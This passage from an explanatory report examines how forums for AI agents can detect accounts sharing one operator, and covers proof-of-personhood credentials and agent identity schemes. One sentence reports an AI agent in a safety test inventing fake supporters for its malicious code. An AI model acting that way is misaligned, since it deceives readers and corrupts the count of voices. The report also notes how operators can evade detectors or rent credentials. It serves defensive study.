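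The fake channels can repeat the campaign's message less often, though. At one campaign post a day, the AUC was still 0.87 to 0.94, but the ten most suspicious channels included, on average, at most one of the campaign's ten. AUC reflects the ranking of every channel, whereas a moderator has time to check only the top of the list. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten fake channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones, or about 30 channels.

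The detector wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 30% of those devoted to alternative views of geopolitics, but none of the eight Israeli channels. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are unreliable. The detector probably flagged these channels because they relay the same news agencies and so resemble each other. A forum using this detector would therefore punish some political communities more than others.

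### What if the honest accounts are models too?

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also placed campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram, where the same model wrote for 100 of the 120 honest channels and the other 20 replayed real posts from official sources. Every detector failed in this setting, and the meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6 on a reworded campaign that it had found perfectly among real channels.

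The main reason was that the honest channels now resembled each other. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times as high as that of the real channels. When the detector was set to catch 80% of the fake channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 honest ones. The fake channels also published more cover posts in the simulation, about 45 a day instead of ten, which would have made them harder to find in any setting.

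This is the closest of these tests to an agent forum, but it probably exaggerates the problem, because all the simulated channels ran on one model and reacted to the same official news. A real forum has different models, owners and instructions. Even so, about half the comments in one archive of Moltbook were exact copies of other comments, so a search for identical text would flag many honest agents there.

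The campaigns also persuaded some of the simulated channels. In each of two runs, 15 honest channels repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged 11 of the 15. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that the channels a campaign influences are among the most likely to be mistaken for members of it. The detector flagged more than half of all the honest channels, so the difference is small. Still, a forum that banned accounts for repeating a story would ban some of the campaign's victims.

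A detector of machine-written text would not reveal which accounts share an operator on a forum for agents, because it would flag almost every account. It might expose a campaign on a forum for people, since a simple classifier could tell the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

### Can defenders use models to link accounts?

Stylometry, the traditional way to identify an author, relies on small habits such as how often someone uses common words. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model from scratch for each of eight authors, using that author's books. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. Forum accounts rarely provide a book's worth of text, and an operator can vary a persona's style by changing its instructions.

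Imitating a particular person is harder. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that prompting a model to write like someone else does not fool software that checks authorship. That helps users who are being impersonated, but someone running many accounts only needs them to look different from each other.

Models can also compare what accounts reveal about their owners. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, with a year's gap between the halves, and tried to match each first half with its second half among 10,000 candidates. One model summarised the personal details in each history. A search then found the 15 most similar candidates, and a model chose the best one. Another model then compared the proposed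 matches with each other to rank them by plausibility.

The researchers could link about a third of the users while keeping 99% of their matches correct. An older method based on which Reddit communities people posted in linked almost none.

Lermen and colleagues' method could be a good way for a forum to catch someone who writes for two accounts by hand or returns after a ban. It works because a real person has one job, one home town and one set of interests, and tends to mention them from both accounts. It is less promising against AI personas, because a model can invent a different life for each one. The researchers tested only real people, so their results do not show how often the method would link invented ones.

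The method also poses a serious risk to honest users. Lermen and colleagues present it as an attack on privacy, since it could just as easily link a whistleblower's anonymous and public accounts.

### Do accounts behave alike over time?

An operator can easily vary the wording of posts, but an account's habits depend partly on the software that runs it. Li used one such habit, the gaps between posts on Moltbook, to judge whether a person was steering an agent. Other researchers have looked at longer sequences of actions.

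*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents each Twitter account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. It divides the string into sessions and measures how much each differs from the last. Ordinary people's behaviour tended to change moderately between sessions, while bots' behaviour tended to change very little or a lot. Accounts in the same campaign usually changed in similar ways.

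The researchers tested this on fox8, a botnet of 1,140 accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and spread cryptocurrency scams, and on 32 state-linked campaigns. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake accounts that are flagged), with 1 being a perfect score.

| What the detector compares | fox8 | Average over 32 campaigns |
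|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Times of activity | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Reposts of the same content | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The fox8 accounts posted fluent text, but two simple detectors still identified them almost perfectly because the accounts shared similar content and were active at unusual hours. A more careful operator could remove these signs, as the Telegram experiment showed for timing.

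*Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied how 12,064 Reddit users chose their next action. The users included 99 accounts that Reddit linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. For each user, the paper estimated a behavioural policy, which is the probability of starting a thread, commenting on one or replying to someone in a given situation, such as when the user's last comment has just received a reply.

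A classifier based on these policies reached an F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for one based on text. The advantage was greatest for new accounts. After three actions, a classifier using a simple version of the policy scored 91.4%, while the text classifier scored 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads, while ordinary newcomers usually replied to existing ones.

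The score was still 90.9% after the researchers replaced 40% of the actions with random ones. But random actions are a poor imitation of an ordinary user, and an operator could presumably tell a capable model to copy the habits of real members. Eighteen of the 99 Russian accounts already behaved much like ordinary users.

The other 81 accounts mostly started threads or commented directly on them, and hardly ever replied to other comments. In one archive of Moltbook, 89% of comments also responded directly to a post, so the habit that exposed Russian accounts on Reddit is normal for honest agents.

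A third method compares whole histories by compressing them. A compression program shortens a file by storing repeated patterns only once, so two similar histories take up little more space together than one does alone. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, used the standard formula:

distance = (*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

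*C*(*x*) is the compressed size of history *x*, and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of histories *x* and *y* joined. If each history compresses to 100 bytes, the distance is 0.1 when the pair compresses to 110 bytes and 0.9 when it compresses to 190.

They applied it to accounts on Ethereum, a blockchain where people open many accounts to collect rewards meant for separate users. In samples with equal numbers of Sybil accounts, ordinary users and trading bots, about 75% of a Sybil account's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybils, compared with the 33% expected by chance. An investigator who has found one Sybil account could therefore look for more among its nearest neighbours, without first training a classifier. But the labels recorded only whether an account was a Sybil, not who ran it, so the neighbours might belong to other operators.

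In a separate test, the method found 100% of Sybils before the researchers heavily altered the accounts' histories to disguise them, and 98% afterward. This test was probably much easier than the main one, where the method's accuracy was only about 70%. The researchers also invented the disguises rather than copying them from real operators.

These methods look for accounts that behave alike, but a well-run campaign might give its accounts different jobs. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues simulated such campaigns in *IO Factory*. They argue that every post and account may look ordinary, and that the evidence lies in how accounts divide up roles, pass a story between sources and adapt to feedback. A simulation can record all of this, but outside researchers rarely have the data to see it on a real platform.

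### What does the infrastructure reveal?

Making agents write better does little to hide the infrastructure behind their accounts. Every account has to connect through some address and run on some computer, and somebody has to pay for it. The most revealing fact about Moltbook's 1.5 million agents was that they had about 17,000 owners, and it came from the site's database rather than from anything the agents wrote.

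Twitter used to show which app had sent each tweet. Pote and colleagues studied this information for 43 influence operations that the company shut down between 2018 and 2021. In one group, 12 accounts shared five apps. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours and consisted entirely of reposts, many from fake local news accounts. This strongly suggests a single operator. Other operators gave their apps misleading names, such as "Twitter for I phone 0".

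Some app names are harder to interpret. Apps with names that began with "erased" followed by a number appeared in campaigns from many countries, which the researchers took as a sign that several operators had rented the same posting service. But Twitter may have given such names to deleted apps, in which case they would not show a common supplier.

Adding app data to five other signs of coordination raised the median AUC across 26 campaigns from 0.56 to 0.64, which is still weak. Nobody outside X can repeat the analysis on current data because the company has removed the app names.

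Shared infrastructure can also link accounts that have nothing to do with each other. In an analysis by Pote and colleagues, a Turkish group and a Russian group ended up in the same cluster only because both used Hootsuite, a commercial tool for scheduling posts. On an agent forum, thousands of unrelated agents may run on OpenClaw or use the same hosting company. A shared payment card or private server would be much stronger evidence of a single operator, but usually only the forum or its suppliers can see those details.

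An operator can buy separate cards, servers and internet connections, but each purchase makes an account more expensive. The company that provides the model may notice links between accounts that the forum can't see, as when Anthropic found that one person was behind 29 Claude accounts.

### How many honest accounts would a detector accuse?

If most accounts on a forum are honest, even a small error rate can produce more false accusations than true ones. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested their coordination detector on equal numbers of fake and genuine accounts. On the state-linked campaigns, its precision averaged 0.89 and its recall 0.88, which corresponds to catching roughly 88% of fake accounts and wrongly flagging roughly 11% of honest ones. The table applies those rates to a forum with 100,000 accounts.

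| Share of accounts that are fake | Fake accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44,000 | 5,500 | 89% |
| 10% | 8,800 | 9,900 | 47% |
| 1% | 880 | 10,890 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 10,989 | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but if 1% of accounts are fake, more than nine in ten of the accounts it flags are honest. For 90% of the flagged accounts to be fake at that same 1% share, it could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 1,000.

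In general, if π is the share of accounts that are fake, *t* the share of fake accounts that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags:

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Lermen and colleagues derive a similar formula for matching accounts, with an extra term for cases in which a true match exists but the model picks the wrong one. They estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a second account, their method could find about 9% of those accounts with 90% of its guesses correct, by making no guess in most cases. A detector can therefore be useful when fake accounts are rare, but only if the forum accepts that it will miss most of them.

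Another option is to flag an account only if it shows two signs, such as similar text and similar timing. Suppose 1% of accounts are fake, each test catches 88% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 11% of honest ones, and the tests' errors are independent. Requiring both signs would reduce the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged from 11% to 1.2% and raise the share of flagged accounts that are fake from 7% to 39%.

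On an agent forum, though, the errors would often not be independent. Two honest agents that run on the same model, wake on the same schedule and read the same feed may write similar comments at similar times. Their shared setup would then make them fail both tests. This is also a problem for MoltGraph's coordination labels.

A forum can reduce these errors by comparing each agent with others that use the same model and schedule, instead of with the whole membership. Two agents would then look suspicious only if they shared something their common software did not explain, such as a series of links that no other similar agent had posted. Even then, the evidence would show a connection between the accounts but not an intention to deceive, because one person may openly run both, or two owners may have installed the same add-on.

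### Would last year's detector catch this year's campaign?

Operators change their methods, so a detector's score on old campaigns may be a poor predictor of its performance on new ones. In the comparison by Ariyarathne and colleagues, the detector that looked for shared reposts scored 0.99 on one Chinese campaign but 0 on two other Chinese campaigns and on seven linked to other countries.

Their own method was much more consistent, with scores between 0.71 and 1 across the 32 campaigns. But they tested it by hiding one account's label at a time, so the classifier could still learn from the other accounts in the same campaign. Investigators facing a new campaign have no such labeled examples. Schneider and colleagues also trained and tested their classifiers on accounts from a single Russian operation, all active between 2015 and 2018.

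Bartnicki and Chudziak came closest to testing detection over time. They split each Ethereum account's history at the midpoint and used the later half to search for similar accounts among the earlier halves. The share of Sybils with at least one other Sybil among their ten nearest neighbours was 93% when the search stayed within the later halves, but 78% when it ran from later halves to earlier ones. Both periods covered the same accounts, so a new operator with different software could cause a larger drop.

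Coordination networks don't need to be trained on old campaigns, but someone still has to decide which shared actions are suspicious. Operators can read the same research and run published detectors on their own accounts before posting. A forum can partly protect itself by keeping its exact rules and its data on payments and connections secret, but this makes it harder for an honest owner to challenge a false accusation.

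## Can proof of personhood keep the count of voices honest?

Detection methods try to identify accounts that share an operator after those accounts have begun to post. Proof of personhood would stop most of the extra accounts at registration by requiring evidence that each one belongs to a different living person. If it worked perfectly, replies from forty accounts would come from forty people, without revealing their identities to the forum.

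*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines a personhood credential as a digital record showing that its issuer believes the holder is a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. The holder can use it on many services under separate pseudonyms that nobody can link, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

Limiting each person to one credential seems to conflict with keeping people anonymous, because the obvious way to enforce the limit is to record everyone's name. Cryptography removes much of this conflict, but only after a person has enrolled.

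### How a forum can count people it cannot identify

Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that admits each person once. Most designs follow roughly these steps:

1. Ana enrols with an issuer, which checks that she is a person and has not enrolled before. It might compare a scan of her eye with every earlier scan.
2. Her phone generates a long random number, the secret, and never reveals it. The phone puts the secret through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and the issuer adds the result to a public list.
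3. When Ana joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum of a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the phone holds the secret behind one of the entries on the list. The forum does not learn which entry.
4. The phone also sends a code called a nullifier, and the proof shows that it calculated the code from the same secret:

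nullifier = *H*(secret, forum name)

*H* is another one-way function. If Ana tries to register again under a different name, her phone can only produce the same code, and the forum rejects her registration. On a second forum, the formula uses that forum's name, so her code is different. The two forums cannot tell that both codes are Ana's without her secret.

Worldcoin's *Protocol Internals*, the developer documentation for an earlier version of World ID, describes such a system. Its codes can be computed from a value other than the forum's name, and that value sets the scope within which a person counts once. A forum that used a new value for every vote could not link Ana's votes to each other, but it also could not use the codes to keep her out after a ban.

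The mathematics guarantees one account per secret, but the system relies on the enrolment check to limit each person to one secret. The mathematics also cannot guarantee that the person who enrolled is still the one using the secret.

### Four ways to stop a second enrolment

| Route | What should stop a second enrolment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World ID) | A comparison with every earlier scan | Few people live near a scanner |
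| Government document (EU wallet) | The state issues one set of identity data per person | The first wallets cannot limit pseudonyms |
| Vouching (BrightID) | Other members confirm each newcomer | Operators can pay people to take part |
| Simultaneous event (pseudonym party, Idena) | Nobody can attend twice at once | People must keep attending |

World ID uses a spherical device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises. According to Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, the Orb converts the image into a numeric code and deletes the image, leaving an encrypted copy on the user's device. Several computers hold fragments of the codes and process them jointly, so none has access to a complete code.

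About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, including roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to company figures in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Larger published counts include people who have only downloaded the app. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reported 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025, when only 12.35 million people had had their eyes scanned by an Orb.

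Government documents could reach far more people. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. Each wallet contains identity data that is unique within that state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets to produce anonymous tokens. An issuer checks the wallet and signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them, as if signing through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The user later uses up a token to enter a site, and the issuer cannot recognise that token even if the site hands it over.

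The first wallets let users get around the limit, though. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet generates, and the current specification lets users delete a pseudonym and create another. A person who does this once gets 2*k* tokens. The issuer could instead recognise the identity data itself, but that would rely on the traceability that the design is supposed to avoid. The wallet's designers consider a proper limit necessary in the long run, but Porcelli found none in any wallet release.

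Vouching networks don't need biometric scanners or governments. On BrightID, for example, people can confirm one another at scheduled video meetings. *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems, contrasts them with identity schemes that rely on official institutions for their authority. But Douceur's warning about vouching applies here, because once an operator gets some accounts accepted, those accounts can help admit more.

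The remaining route relies on each person being in only one place at a time. At a pseudonym party, people gather in a hall, the organisers close the entrances, and each person receives one credential on the way out. Parties in different towns must happen at the same time, or somebody could attend two. The organisers must also be honest, since they could easily give credentials to people who never came. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Personhood*, proposed tying digital identities to physical people as a fairer basis for cryptocurrencies, which otherwise give the most influence to whoever has the most computing power or money.

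### Idena's verified humans had operators

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, moved the simultaneous event online and became the best-documented failure of proof of personhood. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows it until May 2022. Nikulin co-founded Idena, so the paper is unlikely to exaggerate the failure.

Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photos in two orders, only one of which formed a story. An unusually quick person could pass as two or three people but no more, according to an estimate based on anecdotal evidence. Members who passed earned tokens worth about $2 to $14 a round.

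The puzzles kept bots out for the whole period, but operators paid people to solve them and kept control of the resulting accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The operators in Russia and Indonesia who together ran about 14% openly confirmed paying participants, and some photographs they shared showed children taking part.

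The evidence for the other accounts is less direct. Transactions showed that someone other than the member could control them, but members might have chosen this arrangement as a service. The paper rejects this explanation because it found no advertisements for such a service and no customer complaints, which would be surprising for such a large business.

Idena tried to prevent people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each member's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after the sale, and the withdrawal destroyed the account. This seems to have discouraged outright sales, but it did little to stop operators who kept paying the same people to come back.

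One Idena rule did limit the damage by counting the accounts in each openly declared pool as a single voter, so the 27% of accounts outside pools held about 89% of the votes. This worked because the operators mainly wanted the rewards, which pooling made cheaper to collect. An operator who wanted votes would have kept the accounts separate.

Idena's puzzles would also be a much weaker barrier today. Porcelli cites research in which a program passed every challenge in a widely used CAPTCHA system with no more attempts than a person needs. Once a model can solve the puzzles, the simultaneous start no longer helps, because a thousand copies can run at once. In-person events do not have this problem.

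### The case for credentials, and who uses them

Adler and colleagues argue for personhood credentials on the grounds that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. AI can now pass other checks by solving puzzles or faking a selfie with a driving licence, and an operator can easily get phone numbers in bulk. A forum that accepted personhood credentials could label verified accounts, limit how many each person may have, and make bans last.

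They do not claim that this would remove machine-written posts. Someone could still have a model spread false stories from a verified account, but the stories would probably travel less far without many other accounts repeating them. The credential should be judged by how much it limits the scale of deception.

Proof of personhood might work best against deception that nobody planned. During AISI's test in July 2026, an agent invented supporters for its malicious code, which it could do because accounts were free. If the site had required a credential for each account, the agent would have had to recruit real people, which is slower and much more likely to attract attention.

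So far, companies have adopted such checks mostly outside discussion forums. Axios reports that Tinder was extending to the United States a Japanese pilot that let users show a real person was behind their profile. Zoom and DocuSign integrated World ID in April 2026, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The same month, World announced a tool for reserving concert tickets for verified people. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World had launched tools for banks.

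Governments have pushed harder for proof of age than for proof of personhood. In April 2026, the European Commission urged member states to make its age-verification system available by the end of the year. The system uses anonymous proofs much like those in Porcelli's design, but they show only that the user is old enough. One adult could use them to open fifty accounts, so age checks alone do not prevent Sybil attacks.

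### What would it cost to rent a majority?

Under a personhood credential system, an operator who wants another identity has to find another person, so the cost shifts from software to labour. Judging by Idena's rewards, $2 to $14 a round was enough to keep people coming back. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an undated analysis, estimates that an extra BrightID account costs about $50, most of which pays the person who attends the video gathering. These figures are rough guides, and neither is a market price for a World ID or an EU wallet.

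Suppose a forum's members vote 1,100 to 900 against recommending a piece of software. An operator needs 201 more votes to reverse the result, or only 101 if the people who rent out their credentials would otherwise have voted with the majority. The table compares the cost of 201 extra identities with two other cases, using the earlier estimate of 18 cents a month for a persona on a forum without checks.

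| What the operator wants | Extra identities | No check | Rented at $2 to $14 | Bought at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty reports in one thread | 39 | $7 | $78 to $546 | $1,950 |
| To reverse the vote | 201 | $36 | $402 to $2,814 | $10,050 |
| A tenth of a forum with 9,000 honest members | 1,000 | $180 | $2,000 to $14,000 | $50,000 |

The credential makes reversing the vote between 11 and 278 times as expensive. If winning is worth $5,000 to the operator, the $50 price would deter the attack, but even the highest rent would not. A software company might pay $2,814 for a recommendation that thousands of people will read, and a government could easily afford any amount in the table.

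The privacy protection also lets an operator spread the cost of credentials across forums. Each forum receives a different nullifier, so it cannot detect that 201 of its members also vote together elsewhere. An operator who uses the same $10,050 worth of credentials on fifty forums pays $201 per forum. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* similarly argues that each new service that accepts a credential makes it more valuable to an attacker without raising the cost of obtaining one. A credential that is secure enough for a small forum may no longer be once banks and elections use it too.

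Porcelli notes that people who rent out a credential give up their own place on the site. That loss matters to active members but not to the millions of people who have never heard of the forum.

Issuers can make renting harder. Adler and colleagues recommend short expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, although Idena's operators simply paid for each new check. A more promising idea is to let sellers take their credentials back. If a fraction *r* of them do so, and the operator put down a deposit for each registration, the price of a credential that stays under the operator's control rises by:

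(1 / (1 − *r*) − 1) × deposit

With a $100 deposit, the price rises by $100 if half of the sellers reclaim their credentials and by $25 if a fifth do. World ID's 2026 version may have a similar effect because it lets users recover their accounts, so a buyer can't be sure that the seller won't take the account back. None of this helps people who are coerced, because their proofs are as valid as anyone else's.

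### Real people with machine-written opinions

An operator may not need to rent credentials if the people who hold them are willing to post for the cause. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda, a campaign in which "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic".

In one hypothetical case, a campaign app sends an instruction about a tax bill to 5,000 supporters. A model writes a different post for each supporter, based on that person's background and earlier writing. Each supporter approves the post with two taps, and within minutes the subject is trending. The app can then measure which posts did well and adjust the next instruction. Every account would pass a personhood check and might receive a badge for it.

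The 5,000 phones are hypothetical, but companies sell the main components of such a campaign. According to investigative reporting that Kunst and colleagues cite, LogiVote writes unique comments for people to post on their own accounts and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure whether these campaigns change anyone's mind. Some of its evidence comes from marketing material, used only as a record of what the companies say they can do.

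Kunst and colleagues consider whether these tools might be fair, since they give ordinary supporters some of the reach that wealthy interests can already buy. The answer depends partly on what readers are counting. If 5,000 people oppose a tax, they are still 5,000 opponents when a model writes their posts. But if they all post that the tax has closed a local hospital, readers have only one source for that claim. Proof of personhood can therefore keep a count of preferences fairly accurate, but it can't prevent readers from badly overcounting witnesses.

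Existing rules mostly miss the practice because they distinguish people from bots. Kunst and colleagues propose regulating the organisations that run the apps as political committees, which would require them to disclose their role. They also want researcher access to platform data and international standards that penalise platforms for amplifying such content.

On an agent forum, even the two taps are unnecessary. If a thousand owners install the same add-on, their agents may all promote the add-on maker's product, each using a valid credential from a different person. The owners may not know about it.

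### How many agents may one person back?

Agents have no bodies to check, so a forum can only count the people behind them, and it must then decide how many agents each person may have. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

Suppose Ana runs twelve agents and Ben runs one. If the forum gives every agent a vote, Ana has twelve times Ben's influence, and the credential only records that she exists. If the forum allows one agent per credential, Ana has to remove eleven agents that may be doing useful work. A better rule lets her keep all twelve but gives them one shared vote, which the forum can enforce because they register with the same nullifier. On Moltbook, this rule would have reduced 1.5 million potential votes to about 17,000.

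The forum also has to decide whether to show readers which accounts share an owner. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could let each person have, for example, three verified accounts that nobody can link to each other. That protects someone who wants to discuss an illness separately from work. But if agents using all three accounts join the same thread, readers will take them for three people. Displaying a common label would correct the count, but it would also reveal that the agent asking about the illness and the one asking about work have the same owner. As a compromise, the forum could show the label only when two of that person's agents appear in the same discussion.

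An agent can still persuade others when votes are limited. In *Believed but Not Said*, one planted agent caused most of the harm, and one agent needs only one credential. A forum could give each credential holder a daily allowance of posts to divide among their agents. This would prevent flooding but do much less to limit the influence of a single persistent agent.

### Privacy, exclusion and power

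The privacy objection is strongest for biometrics, because people cannot replace their irises after a leak. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders, and that hostile states might try to compromise the devices. Tools for Humanity responds that the Orb deletes the images and that nobody holds a complete iris code. This reduces the risk, but the system still has to keep something derived from every eye to recognise people who return.

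Using official documents to prove personhood avoids the scan but involves the state. In Porcelli's analysis, a government that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, can learn who holds tokens, but not which sites they visit. The government can also cut somebody off by revoking their identity data. Some designs calculate nullifiers from an official identity number, and there are so few possible numbers that somebody could try them all and match nullifiers to people. IPTF, an Ethereum group, describes a defence that splits the key used in the calculation among several parties and limits how many queries anyone can make.

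Even perfect nullifiers hide only the credential. Websites can still link visitors by their network addresses, and the matching method of Lermen and colleagues could connect a person's accounts on two forums from what they write, even if the accounts have different codes.

A forum that required a World ID would exclude almost everyone, since the 17.9 million people who have one are about 0.2% of the world's population. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but full verification still requires an Orb scan, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Some governments have also restricted these scans. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* described legal challenges around the world in early 2025. Document-based systems would exclude people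 without identity documents, and probably many without a suitable phone.

Adler and colleagues' reply is to accept several issuers, so that people can choose between documents, biometrics and social ties. This also means that nobody depends on one organisation. But it weakens the limit. Porcelli gives the number of identities that one person can have on a site as:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₘ

Here *k*₁ is the number that the first of *m* accepted issuers allows, and so on. With five issuers that each allow one, a determined person can have five accounts, while most people will have one. The operator can also use only the cheapest issuer's credentials. If four issuers' credentials cost $100 to rent and the fifth's cost $5, reversing the vote costs about $1,005, roughly what it would cost if the fifth were the only issuer accepted.

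A single issuer would avoid both problems but would concentrate a great deal of power. Age checks in the United States show how quickly this can happen. One company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify ages in states that require it, according to research Porcelli cites. World's founders include Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, so he would profit from both the models that make the check necessary and the check itself. A private issuer can also change its plans. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that World is phasing out the token payments that drove its growth, and TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reported job cuts in June.

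A dishonest issuer would be worse than any rental market, because it could issue credentials for people who do not exist. Porcelli notes that an issuer that skips the checks can admit any number of machines to every site that trusts it, until those sites remove its key. Several governments already run influence campaigns, and a government that also issues identity documents would not need to pay anyone $50 for the use of a credential. A forum could limit the damage by showing which issuer supplied each account's credential and capping the share of votes that can come from any one issuer. However, a cap would also reduce the influence of honest people from large countries.

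## Can agents carry identities that lead back to a responsible owner?

A personhood credential can show that a distinct person is behind an account, but not which of that person's agents wrote a post or whether the person allowed it. An agent ID would supply that link through a verifiable record, attached to the agent, that identifies the agent and who deployed it or on whose behalf it acts. A forum could use these IDs to find the owner of a spamming agent, then ask the owner to switch it off or ban the owner. Stopping a Sybil attack, however, depends less on the IDs than on how hard it is to become an owner.

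### Four questions about one agent

Take an agent called Wren that posts a review of a backup program. Its ID might answer any of four questions.

| Question | Example answer | Use against a Sybil attack |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | Claude Sonnet 5.5 running in OpenClaw | Almost none, because many unrelated owners use the same software |
| Which running copy is it? | Copy 4417, started on Monday | Little, because one owner can start any number of copies |
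| Who deployed it? | Ana, or a code that stands for Ana | The forum can group all of Ana's agents |
| What may it do? | Post reviews and vote until 31 December | The forum can reject anything Ana did not authorise |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on identifying the software and the running copy. Each ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety test results or a record of past incidents. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the "instance", which is roughly a single conversation. A new chat gets a new ID, and so does a regenerated reply. These IDs help an investigator find out which copy misbehaved, but they are useless for counting participants, because one person could obtain a thousand genuine IDs by opening a thousand chats.

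The attributes can be more helpful because they can link an agent to the agents it created. Chan and colleagues describe a scammer whose agent launches several helpers to make phone calls. Each helper's ID points back to the original agent, so the police can trace one call back to the user. The same links would expose a swarm launched by one agent. But a user can break these links by copying a conversation into a new chat by hand, or avoid them by choosing a company that issues no IDs.

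A forum also has to know that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it. Someone could alter the ID on its way to the forum, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and the issuer's signature exposes forgery. Detecting a genuine ID on the wrong agent is harder, because the issuer has to bind the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs. Even then, the forum has to trust the issuer.

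### From owner to agent to forum

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, deal with the owner and the permissions. They extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another or allow an app to read their calendar. In their design, Wren's review would reach the forum roughly as follows:

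1. Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which signs a token containing information about her.
2. She registers Wren with the provider. Wren gets an agent-ID token, which describes the agent and can list its limitations.
3. Ana signs a delegation token saying that Wren may post reviews and vote on this forum until 31 December. It contains a fingerprint of each of the other two tokens, so nobody can reuse it for a different agent.
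4. Wren writes the review and sends it with the tokens. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes carrying the delegation token in the header of an ordinary web request, next to fields that name the agent, the user it represents and its purpose.
5. The forum checks the provider's signature and Ana's, compares the fingerprints, and confirms that the permission covers reviews and is still valid. Then it publishes the review.

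The forum's operators now know that Ana authorised Wren to post reviews, but not whether she read this one or whether Wren has ever used the backup program.

Ana can withdraw the permission by cancelling the token or letting it expire, but cancelling works only if the forum checks the token again. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 halfway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A forum that checked Wren's permission only at login would similarly miss a later cancellation. Checking before every post avoids this, but may also reveal to the identity provider where and how often Wren posts.

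Reid and colleagues point out that systems without a central provider have no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn. These systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for an agent that runs for months.

Permissions also have to stay traceable when one agent passes them to another. If Wren hires a second agent to run speed tests, and that agent hires a third, the forum needs to follow the chain back to Ana. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, found no widely deployed token that carries such a chain in verifiable form. It cites a project at NIST, the US standards agency, that identifies the missing format as an obstacle to companies adopting agents. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is still at an early stage. For now, an agent may reuse its owner's login,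 and the forum then can't tell the two apart.

### What a valid ID proves in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the open schemes for identifying agents on the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft dated 1 September, describes the scheme. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

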